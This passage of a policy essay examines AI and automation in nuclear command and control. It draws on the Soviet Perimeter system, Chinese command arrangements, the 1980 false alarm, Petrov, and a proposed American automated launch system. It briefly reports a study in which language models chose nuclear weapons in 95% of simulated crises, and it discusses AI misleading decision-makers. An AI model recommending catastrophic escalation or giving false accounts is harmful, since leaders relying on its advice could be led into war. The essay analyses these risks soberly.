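The Soviet record partly supports Horowitz and colleagues. Soviet planners feared losing their leaders and most of their missiles, and engineers designed automatic triggers, but the high command apparently rejected them. Fear seems to have created demand for an automatic trigger without being enough to get one accepted. If Podvig is right that an automatic mode existed in the 1980s but went unused, the Soviet Union accepted an automatic trigger only as an option.

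The generals' rejection of the machine is weaker support for AI Frontiers than it first appears, because Danilevich attributed it to the danger of accidental war, not to anyone's wish to keep control. Soviet leaders were also willing to let other people launch without them. They kept the power to switch Perimeter on, but after that the decision could fall to a junior officer in a bunker.

McGuire's explanation has the opposite problem, because leaders who distrusted their officers should have preferred an automatic trigger to a bunker crew, yet most of the evidence suggests that they kept the crew. Distrust might explain why Perimeter can fire missiles without the silo crews, but so might the likelihood that an attack would have killed those crews.

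China is a harder case for the idea that fear of losing its nuclear force is enough to push a state into risky automation. For decades its force was small enough that an attacker might have hoped to destroy it, but China dug tunnels, built decoys and kept most warheads apart from their missiles, which makes a response slower. However, it also lacked the sensors for anything faster. It now has some of those sensors, but its hundreds of new silos give it less reason to fear losing everything.

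Some Chinese scholars have made much the same argument as Horowitz and colleagues. According to Saalman, the 2018 Tsinghua study warned that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems. It also listed other ways to protect a second strike, such as attacking or deceiving the enemy's sensors. A government worried about its second strike therefore has alternatives to automation, and its choice among them may depend on what its engineers can build.

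China's command arrangements, as far as outsiders know them, fit the argument from control fairly well. Most warheads are in storage, and a launch order would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units. This direct route increases a leader's power because fewer commanders can delay or change the order. But according to AI Frontiers, the chairman alone has launch authority, while according to the American study that Saalman cites, the commission has it. If the commission decides together, one man's wish for control explains less. Outsiders also don't know what plans China has made in case its leaders die, which is the case where the argument is weakest.

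China's promises do little to help analysts judge the risk. In 2024, Xi and Biden called for human control over nuclear weapons. China's November 2025 white paper called for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without naming nuclear ones. Saalman treats the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift. Ford thinks the 2024 promise was easy to make, and according to AI Frontiers, neither leader would have considered anything else. If they are right that China gave up nothing by making the promise, dropping the word "nuclear" is also weak evidence of a change in plans.

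### Automatic launch and faulty advice

Leaving Perimeter aside, nearly all these analysts think a fully automatic launch is unlikely. They disagree much more about whether machines could mislead the people who decide whether to launch.

Shanahan is among the most worried. He expects people to trust machines too much in a crisis, a tendency called automation bias, and errors to spread between connected systems. A president might not know that AI had shaped the intelligence they received. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) extends the concern to software outside the nuclear forces. An opaque AI recommendation about a conventional battle could bias a commander towards acting, and an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces could look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent.

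AI Frontiers doubts that leaders would follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. This may be true of advice to launch, but leaders could still believe a machine's false account of the enemy's actions and decide to launch themselves. AI Frontiers partly acknowledges this danger, since it lists misperception among the ways AI makes war more likely.

Ford compares AI advice with what he believes a president has now, a limited menu of prepared attacks and a few minutes to choose. Software that could quickly remove some targets and estimate civilian deaths might improve the decision. McGuire goes further and calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, because he expects large benefits for early warning. In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) weigh the optimistic argument that AI can process huge amounts of warning data quickly against the objection that there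 is very little experience of nuclear war to train it on.

The AI Frontiers article also cites a King's College London study in which language models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. This result is relevant to how far to trust such a model's advice, but it is not evidence that any government will let a model make the decision.

Podvig uses an American false alarm, which lasted about half an hour, to test the value of a human operator. At 02:25 on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Officers ordered bomber crews to start their engines, although the main warning centre reported that no sensor had detected anything and the officers could see some of the sensor data. At 02:49, when staff at every command post were reportedly convinced that the data were false,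 the duty officer at the Pentagon still called a higher-level conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

Three days later it happened again, and the crews started their engines even though the warning centre already knew of the fault and was trying to reproduce it. The cause was a 47-cent chip that put stray 2s into the messages giving the number of incoming missiles.

Podvig concludes that operators tend to follow their checklists, and that people who expect an attack at any minute write their checklists accordingly. He considers these assumptions more important than the technology. His evidence can also be read more favorably to the officers, because nobody called the conference that would have brought in the president. They were slow and not very logical, but they stopped the error, whereas a program designed to act on the same display would have done so without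 delay.

The same difference appears in accounts of the 1983 incident in which the Soviet Oko system falsely reported American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Su and colleagues use the incident as a warning about immature automation. Podvig argues that an operator is useful only if he can conclude, as Petrov apparently did, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.

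CNAS rates the risk in such cases by the role people play, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. In 1980 the chip corrupted the displays at several command posts at once, but it was not a single point of failure for the decision, because the sensors provided separate evidence. A warning system that used AI to merge the data from all its sensors into one picture might remove that protection, even if an officer still had to approve every launch.

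An analyst can also judge the risk high without assessing the machines themselves. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and the West understand deterrence differently, and that AI systems built on different assumptions could misread each other's signals. She states that she makes no empirical claims about AI in Russia's nuclear decisions. Her argument is a reason to worry about what would happen if Russia used such systems, but it is not evidence that Russia does.

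### An American dead hand

An estimate of another country's weapons can lead analysts to propose new systems for their own, as it did in Lowther and McGiffin's article. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to respond. A missile from a submarine might take 15 minutes to arrive, and a hypersonic cruise missile perhaps six. They considered three remedies: forces better able to survive an attack, a policy of striking first when intelligence warned of an attack, and weapons placed close enough to the adversary to put its leaders under the same time pressure. They found drawbacks in all three and suggested a fourth, an AI system that would detect an attack, pick a response from options the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out.

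They mentioned Perimeter as a precedent and acknowledged that their system would go well beyond it, but the gap is wider than they suggested. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions on Soviet or Russian soil, and in Yarynich's account a person then decides whether to launch. The proposed American system would act on its own assessment of an *incoming* attack, when the president might still be alive and the alarm might be false. The Soviet high command's choices are therefore a poor precedent for it, particularly if the command rejected even an automatic trigger that required explosions first.

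In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) first challenged the article's estimate of the threat. He pointed out that Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. He also argued that the Poseidon underwater vehicle cannot reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of US Strategic Command. He considered cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington a real problem, but a decades-old one. He compared the article's reasoning to Team B's.

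He was probably right about Avangard if satellites see the launch. AI Frontiers says that gliders can cut the time for a decision to under ten minutes, because they come much closer before sensors detect them. The two seem to measure that time from different moments. A president willing to act on satellite data alone would gain a little time against a glider, while one who waited for radar confirmation could lose most of the time available to decide. Their disagreement about gliders is therefore a disagreement about how much evidence a leader should require before acting.

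O'Brien then argued that the system would fail even if the threat were real. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go. O'Brien replied that a Go player can always see where the pieces are, whereas in a war enemies would feed the system false data and destroy its sensors. He preferred cheaper remedies, such as mobile command posts, submarines carrying sealed instructions from the president, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

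The two sides also differ over which disaster to guard against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automatic system cut the yearly chance of a surprise attack from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, but added a 2 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake. The total chance of disaster would rise from 3 to 4 in 1,000. The system would be worth having only to someone who thought a surprise attack was more than twice as bad as a mistaken launch. That view is hard to defend, since the country hit by mistake would probably retaliate.

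Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than their title. They wrote that the United States "may need" such a system, admitted that AI is no panacea, and said that their primary concern was not whether America built one. The Biden administration instead promised in 2022 to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, and Congress later wrote a similar requirement into law. McGuire recalls that when he first suggested such a promise in 2021, defence officials found it strange and wondered why anyone would do otherwise.

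A reader abroad could easily have missed all this. An analyst in Moscow or Beijing who took the article for official US thinking would have made the same mistake that Western readers made about General Gerasimov's speech. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a state is considering less human oversight could be destabilising.
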